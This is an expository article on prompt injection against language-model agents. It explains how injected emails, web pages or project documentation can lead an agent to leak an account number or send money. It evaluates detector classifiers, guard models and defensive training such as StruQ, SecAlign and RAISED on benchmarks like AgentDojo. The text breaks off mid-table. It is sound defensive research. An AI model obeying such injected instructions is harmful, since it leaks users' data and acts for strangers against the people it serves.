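# Guarantees against prompt injection in language model agents, and whether learned defences are enough

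## How outside text takes over an agent, and what a guarantee would mean

A language model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model chooses a tool call, such as reading an inbox or opening a web page, and ordinary code carries it out. The model then reads the result and chooses again, until the task is done. Strangers write much of the text an agent reads. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in that text, and the agent follows them with whatever access its user has given it.

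Developers defend agents against prompt injection in two broad ways. Learned defences rely on trained models: a detector that scores incoming text for hidden instructions, a guard model (a second language model that judges the agent's inputs or actions), or the agent's own model, given safety training. Other defences put ordinary code around the model, such as labels that mark data as untrusted or secret, or a reference monitor, a small trusted program that checks every tool call against fixed rules. Judging either approach requires knowing how the attack gets in and what would count as stopping it.

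### The agent loop

Take a mail assistant with four tools. It can read the user's inbox, look up the user's account number, fetch web pages and send email. The user asks it to summarise the day's mail. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the mail assistant would work in much the same way:

1. The agent program assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, descriptions of the four tools and the user's request. It converts the prompt into tokens, the integers that stand for pieces of text.
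2. The model reads the tokens and produces new ones. These are either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here the model asks for the inbox.
3. The program runs the call and appends the result, the text of the day's emails, to the prompt.
4. The program queries the model again with the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer for the user.

At each step, the program sends the model the entire previous prompt with new text added at the end. An email that arrives in step 3 therefore stays in the model's input for every later decision, including those for later requests in the same conversation, until the history grows too long and the program compresses it.

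Now suppose that one of the emails tells the assistant to look up the account number and send it to an outside address. On its next pass, the model has to choose a step based on text that contains both the user's request and the stranger's. If it chooses the lookup, the account number enters the prompt, and on the following pass the model sends it to the outside address. The assistant may then write a good summary, which is all the user sees.

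Attackers already send such mail. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails built to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers. In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three related methods, collectively called ReLeak, for stealing data through Microsoft's assistant without the victim clicking anything.

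### Instructions and data in one stream

Special tags in the prompt separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools, and training teaches the model to give each a different weight. But the tags are tokens in the same stream as everything else, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used a model's internal activations to measure how well it keeps track of role tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which tag surrounded a given token. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect on the activations. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the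 correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation sat inside user tags. The model's internal representation of the role followed the style of the text rather than the tag.

That conversation is one case on one small model, gpt-oss-20b, but text in a user's style inside tool tags had a similar effect in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Agents seem to give an email some of the user's authority when it sounds like the user.

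### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that a translation program built on the model GPT-3 would drop its task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to do so. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the developer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the text itself contains commands.

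Programmers can prevent that with a parameterised query, which gives the database a command with an empty slot. The command's structure is fixed before the visitor's text goes into the slot as a value, so the text cannot become a command, whatever it contains. Willison hoped for a language model with the same two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he admitted that he had no reliable answer. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that such "parameterized prompts" looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

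The obstacle is that a language model has no parsing stage that could finish before the data arrive. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that SQL has a grammar, whereas natural language has nothing comparable that separates a command from a quoted command. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

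Another difference probably matters more for agents. A value in a SQL slot can change which rows come back but never which command runs. The mail assistant's output has to depend on the emails it summarises, and the same computation also produces its next tool call, so the emails can affect that call too. Researchers have tried to build a similar separation between instructions and data into models. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the internal vectors of data tokens so that instructions and data enter the model in different forms. This makes it easier for the model to avoid executing an injection, but it falls far short of the guarantee that a parameterised query provides.

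David C suggests a different comparison, to the confused deputy, which is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should limit what a model can do once an attack has succeeded.

### The attacker, and what there is to protect

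Goodside's attack was direct, meaning that the hostile text came in through the user's own input. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In this form, the attacker plants text where the model will later retrieve it and never touches the system. They demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion tools. They also foresaw attacks on mail assistants, including email that makes an assistant forward the injection to new victims. Indirect injection is the greater threat to agents, because the person harmed is a user who did nothing wrong.

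Narisetty and colleagues set out the threat model now common in this literature. The attacker can write to at least one untrusted channel, such as email, a web page, a shared file or another tool result. The attacker also knows how the system works, including its defences, and adapts to them by trying variants and keeping what works. The attacker cannot alter the model's weights or the code that enforces the rules, though some studies let the attacker read the weights. The user's own words count as trusted, which is a simplification, since people paste in text from elsewhere.

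In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that a defence should be judged by its strongest possible attacker, even if few real attackers know so much. Computer security has always used this standard, they say, because anyone can build a defence that stops a fixed list of attacks. They also assume that the attacker has ample computing power, because a cluster of processors running for a day should not be able to defeat a defence that works.

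Two things need protection. Integrity of actions means that a stranger's text does not decide what the assistant does. Confidentiality of data means that the account number does not reach anyone who should not have it. The attack on the mail assistant violates both, but an attack can easily violate only one. For example, an email that got an assistant to delete messages would violate integrity without leaking any data.

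An agent can also leak private data without an attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 engineering post, describes a user, Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who is curious but not yet allowed to see the figures, has also written. The agent may well include them in its reply to Marco. Even a detector that caught every injection would miss this leak, because there is no injection to catch. The mail assistant's fetch tool can also leak data, since a request for a web page can carry the account number in its address.

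Summarising mail is a fairly easy test, because nothing in the emails should trigger an action. In a harder variant, the user tells the assistant, "Answer my accountant's email and do what she asks." She asks for the account number. The user wants the assistant to look it up and send it, so an assistant that ignored every instruction in an email would fail at its job. An attacker posing as the accountant can steal the number by having the reply sent to a different address, without needing a suspicious tool call. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in the area.

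### Three kinds of claim

People who say that a defence "works" may mean very different things by it.

Usually they mean a measured attack success rate, the share of a set of test attacks that succeeded. Such rates depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat compared results that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The rate over many attempts can't be extrapolated from the single-attempt rate. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would almost certainly succeed by the thirtieth, so some targets evidently resist far longer than others.

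A statistical bound goes further and limits the true rate, with stated confidence. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 200 attempts gives *p* ≈ 1.5%. So if all 200 attempts fail, we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1.5%, provided that future attacks come from the same distribution as the tested ones. An adaptive attacker deliberately violates that condition. Even at a 1.5% rate, a hundred independent hostile emails would have a chance of more than 75% of producing at least one success.

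A proof covers all inputs. For the mail assistant, one might want to prove that no email, whatever its wording, can cause the account number to be sent to an address the user has not approved. Nobody knows how to prove this by analysing the weights of a large model. The workable approach is to assume that the model may request any call at all, and to prove that the code around it blocks the forbidden ones. This proof holds only if every outgoing call, including web fetches, passes through the check and the list of approved addresses is correct. It also guarantees only the property it states, so the assistant could keep the account number safe and still write an entirely false summary.

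Proofs can also show that a guarantee is impossible. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider models that process trusted instructions and untrusted text through one shared pathway. They prove that nothing inside that pathway can guarantee that a control decision, such as whether to authorise a tool call, will stay the same when a text is encoded differently without changing its meaning. The proof assumes, rather than derives, that the internal representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap in the model's deeper layers. The theorem does not apply to designs in which a separate program authorises the calls. It rules out perfect prevention inside the model but does not estimate how often attacks succeed.

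### How AgentDojo keeps score

Many of the measured rates in this field come from one benchmark. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud drive, a Slack team, a travel agency and an online bank. An agent works in them through 74 tools that read and change the stored data. There are 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 27 injection tasks, each with a goal for the attacker, such as getting a security code sent to an outside address. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives 629 security cases. (The benchmark has since grown: *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations.)

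The attacker's text goes in places an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email. After the run, one function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker got what they wanted. For the mail assistant, the second function would look for a sent message containing the account number. Both functions are ordinary code rather than language models, because an injection that can take over the agent might also take over a model judging the result.

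This produces three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met. A defence has to be judged on all three, because an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero but completes no user tasks.

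A low attack success rate on AgentDojo shows only how well a defence held up against the attacks tested. Nasr and colleagues tried two defences that use only prompting, one that marks off part of the prompt with special delimiters and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The benchmark's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time on the same benchmark. Debenedetti and colleagues had expected something like this and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks.

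Attack success also depends on the mix of tasks. Narisetty and colleagues ran part of the benchmark on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with no defence. Attacks succeeded in 58.3% of the Slack cases, 19.0% of the banking cases and none of the workspace cases. In a representative workspace run, the model received the injected text but ignored it and kept summarising appointments. The Slack and banking tasks already had the agent posting messages or moving money, so it could carry out an injected action alongside the user's task. They used only eight user tasks per environment, and a stronger model might behave differently. But the pattern is consistent with the original benchmark, where the tools required for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack in 17% of cases. Limiting the agent to the tools it needs would not prevent those attacks, so a defence has to distinguish legitimate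 uses of a tool from hostile ones.

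## Classifiers that screen what the agent reads

The easiest learned defence to add leaves the agent unchanged and puts a detector between its tools and its model. The detector scores how likely the text from each tool is to contain an injection, and blocks text that scores too high before the model reads it.

### From text to verdict

Prompt Guard 2, which Meta distributes free of charge, is a typical detector. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model card for the larger of its two versions, the company took an open language model from Microsoft and trained it to separate harmless text from known attacks. In the mail assistant it would work like this:

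1. The inbox tool returns the day's emails. Before adding them to the prompt, the agent program passes them to the detector.
2. The detector can read only 512 tokens at a time, so the program cuts longer text into segments.
3. The detector gives each segment a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the segment looks more like an attack. The program keeps the highest score.
4. The program compares that score with a threshold, often 0.5. If the score is lower, the emails enter the prompt unchanged. If it is higher, the program drops them, or stops the task and asks a person.

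*RAISED* (2026), a study of a different defence, used Prompt Guard 2 as a comparison and replaced each entire flagged tool result with a notice that data had been omitted. If the inbox tool returns all the emails as one result, a single flagged email would cause them all to be removed, and the user would get no summary.

The labels in the training data determine what a detector flags. Meta labels a text malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. An email that tells the assistant to forget its task fits that definition, but one that simply asks for the account number may not. The first version of Prompt Guard, Meta's detector, had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions. Meta dropped that label because it was too broad to be useful.

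Some detectors take the internal activations of the agent's own model as input instead of the text. These detectors, called linear probes, compute a weighted sum of the activations, so running them adds almost no computation. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, report that Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

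### False alarms and base rates

Two numbers describe a detector at a given threshold. The true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of malicious texts that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A detection rate means little on its own, because a detector that flagged everything would have a rate of 100%. Researchers therefore often set the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate and then compare detection rates.

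A detector needs a low false-positive rate because nearly everything an agent reads is harmless. Suppose one tool output in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 82.2% of malicious outputs with a 1% false-positive rate. Out of a million outputs, it would catch about 82 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. That is roughly 120 false alarms for every attack caught.

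The share of text that is malicious varies widely between settings. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. This is probably an underestimate, because they searched for known phrases. At that rate, the same detector would raise about 1,500 false alarms for every true one. The share is much higher in job applications. Kale and Vishwanath found injections in close to 1% of résumés, which would give about as many true alarms as false ones. Even that may be low, because *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) presents its counts as lower bounds.

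For the user, the important measure is how often a false alarm ruins a task. If an agent reads 20 harmless outputs and each has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it falls to about 2%. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing detectors at that stricter rate. On its benchmark, the best earlier detector caught 9.4% of attacks at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and the paper's own detector caught 65.3%.

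### Fifteen detectors on agent outputs

Developers usually choose a detector by its scores on public benchmarks. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) asked whether those scores predict how a detector behaves inside an agent. Agents mostly read records, lists and confirmations, which look very different from the prompts and documents in many detector tests.

To collect tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls that AgentDojo provides for each user task, with no language model and no attack in the data. This gave 339 outputs from 97 tasks.

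To get malicious outputs, Liu planted the benchmark's stock attacks in the data and ran the same calls again. An output counted as injected if it differed from the output of the same call in the clean run. Liu calls this differential replay. Liu had first searched the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats an output, so the search missed every copy of one attack and labelled those outputs harmless. Any detector that caught them would have appeared to raise false alarms.

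Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Replaying its 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. The benchmark has no attacks, so Liu took some from another collection, InjecAgent, and inserted them into product names, which sellers would write on a real marketplace. The third test set came from BIPIA, a benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and programming answers.

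The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold, and a task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's harmless outputs. The last three columns give detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
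|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

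PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but close to the worst on AgentDojo. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* relied on BIPIA in 2025 when it concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flags a fifth of the harmless outputs. One false alarm, a bank tool's confirmation that a password had been updated, scored 1.00.

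Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With fifteen detectors, a correlation of 0.28 is too weak to distinguish from chance.

False alarms were more predictable. Detectors ranked similarly by false-positive rate on AgentDojo and τ-bench, with a correlation of 0.67. But a detector's false-positive rate on ordinary prose did not predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. Developers can easily measure false-positive rates on their own agent's outputs, since this requires no attacks.

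The results also give a rough check on the independence assumption. AgentDojo tasks produced 3.5 outputs on average, so if errors were independent, PIGuard's false alarm rate of 29.5% per output would block about 70% of tasks. It actually blocked 59.8%. False alarms seem to cluster somewhat within tasks, though part of the gap comes from the tasks' uneven length.

Liu's detection rates probably overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. Liu set each detector's threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on the same harmless outputs used in the test, whereas a developer has to choose a threshold in advance. The attacks also came from public benchmarks and were not adapted to any detector, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds. Neither problem affects the false-alarm rates at the default thresholds.

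### What the detectors had learned

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could search it for benchmark text. The data contained 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and PIGuard's data included 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half but none from the test half. Liu's 95.1% comes from the test half alone, so PIGuard had not memorised those attacks, but it had trained on very similar ones inserted into the same kinds of emails and tables.

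PIGuard's training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts and not inside tool results. When Liu put the attacks into τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing the other nine, so training on an attack made no difference when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

Horizon-Labs is the best detector on both agent benchmarks, and the script that assembles its training data is public. Liu searched the five relevant datasets and found no attack text from any of the benchmarks, but did find instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs similar in form to their training inputs.

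That seems right, but the searches found only exact copies, and only two detectors had enough published data to search. Prompt Guard 2 also fits the pattern less well. Its model card mentions no training on tool outputs, yet it caught more than half of the attacks in both agent benchmarks.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. Their AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, was 0.996 when the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, and 0.912 when Fomin left a whole dataset out of training. A second classifier could identify a text's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, so a detector can easily learn a dataset's style instead of the features that mark an attack. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

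Kale and Vishwanath found an even cruder shortcut in probes for agents. The usual test compares moments when an agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. A classifier scored an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on that test using only seven numbers about the conversation, such as its length and the number of steps so far, and none of its text. Probes trained in the usual way also reacted to anything that looked like an instruction. Ordinary mail contains many harmless requests to a human reader, such as one to bring a laptop to a workshop. At the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 90% of such requests. When the researchers added clean runs and harmless look-alikes to the training data, the figure fell to 33%.

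All this makes the detection rate a developer reports for its own classifier hard to interpret. Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 catches 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, on a private benchmark of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. At the same false-positive rate, Liu measured detection rates of 69.4%, 57.9% and 10.4% on the three injection benchmarks. Fomin found that it caught 37.3% of indirect injections and flagged 0.4% of harmless texts. Meta warns in the model card that results depend on the application, and recommends that application developers train the classifier further on their own data.

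### The case for using one anyway

A detector is easy to add and runs quickly. Jacob and colleagues call detectors "plug-and-play" because a developer can put one in front of any model without retraining it. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 takes 92 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics processor, and the smaller version takes 19. The best recent detectors also rarely block legitimate tasks. Horizon-Labs would have blocked none of the tasks in AgentDojo and 1.6% of those in τ-bench, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 would have blocked 2.1% in AgentDojo and none in τ-bench.

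Many real attacks may also be easy to catch. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they confirmed on the web, and that 99% of the injections tried to override the model's task directly, which is the pattern Prompt Guard 2 is trained to recognise. These figures partly reflect the search method, though, because the researchers looked for phrases of that kind and would have missed subtler injections.

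False alarms matter less if the detector only selects text for a slower second check, such as a language model that reads the whole conversation. Kale and Vishwanath estimated the checking time for traffic in which 1% of outputs carry an attack. At the default threshold, a probe trained in the usual way sent 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check, which would take about 88 hours at one second each. Their improved probe sent 74,000, which would take 21 hours.

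Using normal traffic to set the threshold helped further. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal outputs in the applications used for training, the improved probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. It caught 82% in applications it had not trained on. These estimates assume the second check never misses an attack, which is optimistic, because a language model that reads the attack can be fooled too.

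Liu also tested two general-purpose language models as judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each received the user's request and the tool output, and classified whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the two agent benchmarks. The best detectors caught more attacks and used less computation. Llama's training data predates AgentDojo, so it cannot have memorised that benchmark's attacks.

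Nearly every approach missed most injections with certain goals. PIGuard caught 93% of the BIPIA injections that ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task, but no other approach caught more than 39%. The Qwen judge caught only 1% of injections that change how the model answers the user's own question. In the mail assistant, such an injection could be an email that alters the summary without asking for a tool call. The judge's instructions covered unwanted actions and tasks, so different wording might catch more, probably with more false alarms.

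### Attacks that read like documentation

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, November 2026) tests detectors on attacks against a coding agent. Much of the injected text resembles ordinary project documentation. In one scenario, a contributor guide presents sending a file of secrets to an approved service as normal team procedure.

For each of 19 attack scenarios, Singh and Srinivasa joined the files into one text and ran it through Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's classifier (ProtectAI v2 in Liu's study). Neither classifier flagged any of the 19 texts. Both flagged three blatant jailbreak-style texts, which confirmed that they responded to obvious attacks. Singh and Srinivasa also tried five examples of data that an agent might send out, four with invented sensitive data and one harmless summary. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of these and Protect AI's classifier flagged three.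 The examples contained no injected instructions, so passing them was not a failure to detect an injection.

The detection rate of 0 out of 19 is weaker evidence than it looks. The test cut each text off after 512 tokens and did not record what was removed, so in some scenarios the detectors may not have received the injected passage. The test also joined the files together, whereas an agent would read them one at a time. Singh and Srinivasa did not record the exact model versions, and they say the results cannot show whether the documentary style caused the misses.

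They also ran Prompt Guard 2 live, through the scanner in Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit, on three banking tasks from AgentDojo. The scanner let through all 26 tool results, including eight that carried the attack. The attack reached the agent in four of the six attacked runs, and in all four the agent sent simulated money to the attacker, as it had without the scanner.

This does not necessarily contradict the 69.4% that Liu measured for the same detector on AgentDojo. The scanner blocked only text that scored 0.9 or higher. Liu's threshold was probably below 0.5, because at 0.5 Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 0.6% of clean outputs. Three tasks, each repeated once with identical results, are also too few to estimate a detection rate.

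## Training the agent model to ignore injected instructions

Instead of using a detector to block hostile emails, developers can train the agent's model to ignore the instructions in them and continue with the user's task. The mail assistant would still receive the email that asks for the account number, but it would write its summary without calling the lookup tool. No harmless email would be blocked by a false alarm. However, the model that reads the attack still chooses the agent's next step.

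### Teaching a model whom to obey

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions rank first, the user's second and text from tools last. To teach a model this ranking, they built training examples in which instructions from different levels conflict. The target answer is the one the model would have given without the lower-ranking instruction. In other examples the lower-ranking instruction is compatible with the higher one, and the model should follow it. Without these, the model might learn to ignore its users as well.

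As a simplification, the model was trained to ignore every instruction in tool outputs. This works when the user wants a summary of the inbox, but not when the user has asked the assistant to follow the instructions in an email from the accountant.

StruQ, published the same year by Chen, Piet, Sitawarin and Wagner, comes closer to a parameterised query. The program puts the user's task and the untrusted text into separate slots, with reserved tokens marking the boundary. It deletes any copy of those tokens from the untrusted text so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. Fine-tuning then trains the model on many examples that have an instruction planted in the untrusted text, and the target output is always the answer to the user's task. Ordinary code guarantees where the boundary is, but the model's tendency to ignore instructions in the untrusted text comes only from the fine-tuning.

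### Preference pairs

Fine-tuning of this kind raises the probability of the right answer without directly penalising the wrong one. SecAlign (2025), from an overlapping group of researchers, adds the penalty by training on pairs of answers. For the mail assistant, one training example might consist of:

- **Prompt:** the user's request for a summary, followed by the day's emails, one of which tells the assistant to send the account number to an outside address.
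- **Preferred response:** a summary of the emails.
- **Rejected response:** a call to the account lookup tool.

SecAlign uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Let *x* be the prompt, *y*⁺ the preferred response and *y*⁻ the rejected one. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy from before training. The method minimises

−log σ( β [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

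where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the summary has become since training began, and the second does the same for the lookup. Training therefore rewards a widening gap between them.

The gap can widen in more than one way. The bracket equals log 20 if the summary becomes twice as likely and the lookup ten times less likely, or if the summary becomes half as likely and the lookup forty times less likely. The objective scores both outcomes equally, although in the second case the model has become less likely to give the answer it was supposed to prefer.

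Meta SecAlign is a set of open-weight models trained with a revised recipe called SecAlign++. It now uses the original model's own responses as the preferred ones, which keeps the training targets closer to the model's normal behaviour. StruQ and Meta SecAlign both made fixed attacks succeed less often, but adaptive attacks later succeeded against both.

### What the training costs, and RAISED

A model that learns to resist instructions in tool outputs may also stop acting on useful outputs. *RAISED* describes a user who asks an agent to change a password and finish without further help. A tool output contains the verification code. The original model uses the code and completes the change, but a model with defensive training stops and asks the user for the code. During training, acting on text from a tool was nearly always wrong, so the model easily learned to avoid it.

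Defensive training also changes answers that have nothing to do with tools. The researchers trained copies of Google's open model Gemma-4-12B on the same 5,000 attacked runs with different objectives, and compared each copy with the original on 500 ordinary questions. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities to every possible next token. DPO produced 29 times the divergence that RAISED's own objective did, and plain fine-tuning produced 44 times as much. The researchers say only that this drift might contribute to the loss of usefulness.

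RAISED's objective is self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a frozen copy of itself:

1. The frozen copy invents a small working environment, with data, tools written as code, a user request and a success check. The researchers steer it towards tasks that require acting on legitimate guidance from a tool.
2. The frozen copy attempts the task with no attack present. For runs that they keep, the researchers record the probabilities it gave to each next token.
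3. In a separate call, the frozen copy plays the attacker. It writes an injection and chooses where in a tool output to put it, without seeing the user's request.
4. The copy in training reads either the clean run or the attacked one. In both cases, training pushes its next-token probabilities towards those recorded in step 2.

So the mail assistant should respond to the attacked inbox exactly as the original model would respond to the same inbox without the injection. Both versions keep the legitimate parts of every tool output, so training gives the model no incentive to distrust them.

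The researchers compared this with earlier defences on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks in which outside content may contain instructions the agent has to follow. These are the results for Gemma:

| Defence | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDojo: utility under attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
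| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 37.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

Both trained defences stop nearly all of these attacks. SecAlign++ loses 16 points of benign utility on AgentDyn, where legitimate instructions often arrive through tools, while RAISED loses fewer than two. Prompt Guard 2 has almost no effect on utility when there is no attack, but during an attack it removes whole tool results, and the agent completes fewer user tasks than it would with no defence.

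On a second model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, RAISED cut attack success on AgentDojo from 11.7% to 0.5%, while SecAlign++ cut it to 4.0% with the same benign utility. SecAlign++ did better on WorkBench, a set of office tasks without attacks, where it raised Gemma's score from 55.9% to 66.0% and RAISED raised it to 61.5%. The researchers chose a fairly early stopping point for SecAlign++ to protect its utility. Longer training would have made it resist more attacks but reduced its utility further.

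The larger limitation is that all of these attacks were chosen in advance and not tailored to the defended model. RAISED's threat model excludes attackers who see one attempt fail and try another. The developers present RAISED as one layer of defence, to be used alongside access controls and sandboxing.

### One attempt, ten or a hundred

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security company Gray Swan for that model, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

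If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% in ten attempts and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% in a hundred. The first prediction is slightly too high and the second is much too high.

A simple mixture of scenarios nearly reproduces all three measurements. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of working in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%, the success rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. The true mixture is surely more complicated, and attempts on the same scenario may also resemble each other, so that one failure makes the next more likely. But the measurements suggest, as the Opus 4.6 figures did, that some scenarios withstand far more attempts than others.

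That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a hundred attempts are too few to distinguish a scenario that is immune from one in which an attack works once in 100,000 tries. And an attacker who can choose a target will choose an easy one, so the attack success rate in the weakest scenarios probably matters more to a developer than the average.

An attacker can also repeat an attack by sending the same email to many people. Anthropic points out that the sender could reach a thousand inboxes without knowing whose they are. At a 4.7% success rate, we'd expect about 47 of the agents reading those inboxes to follow the injected instructions, if the mix of tasks resembled the test. The outcomes would not be independent, because a text that works on one copy of a model will often work on another copy in the same situation.

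### Published figures for models of 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 has the most detailed public figures of this kind. The five tests used different attackers and numbers of attempts. Scenario counts in the last two columns include only scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Who attacked | Attempts | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
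|---|---|---|---|---|
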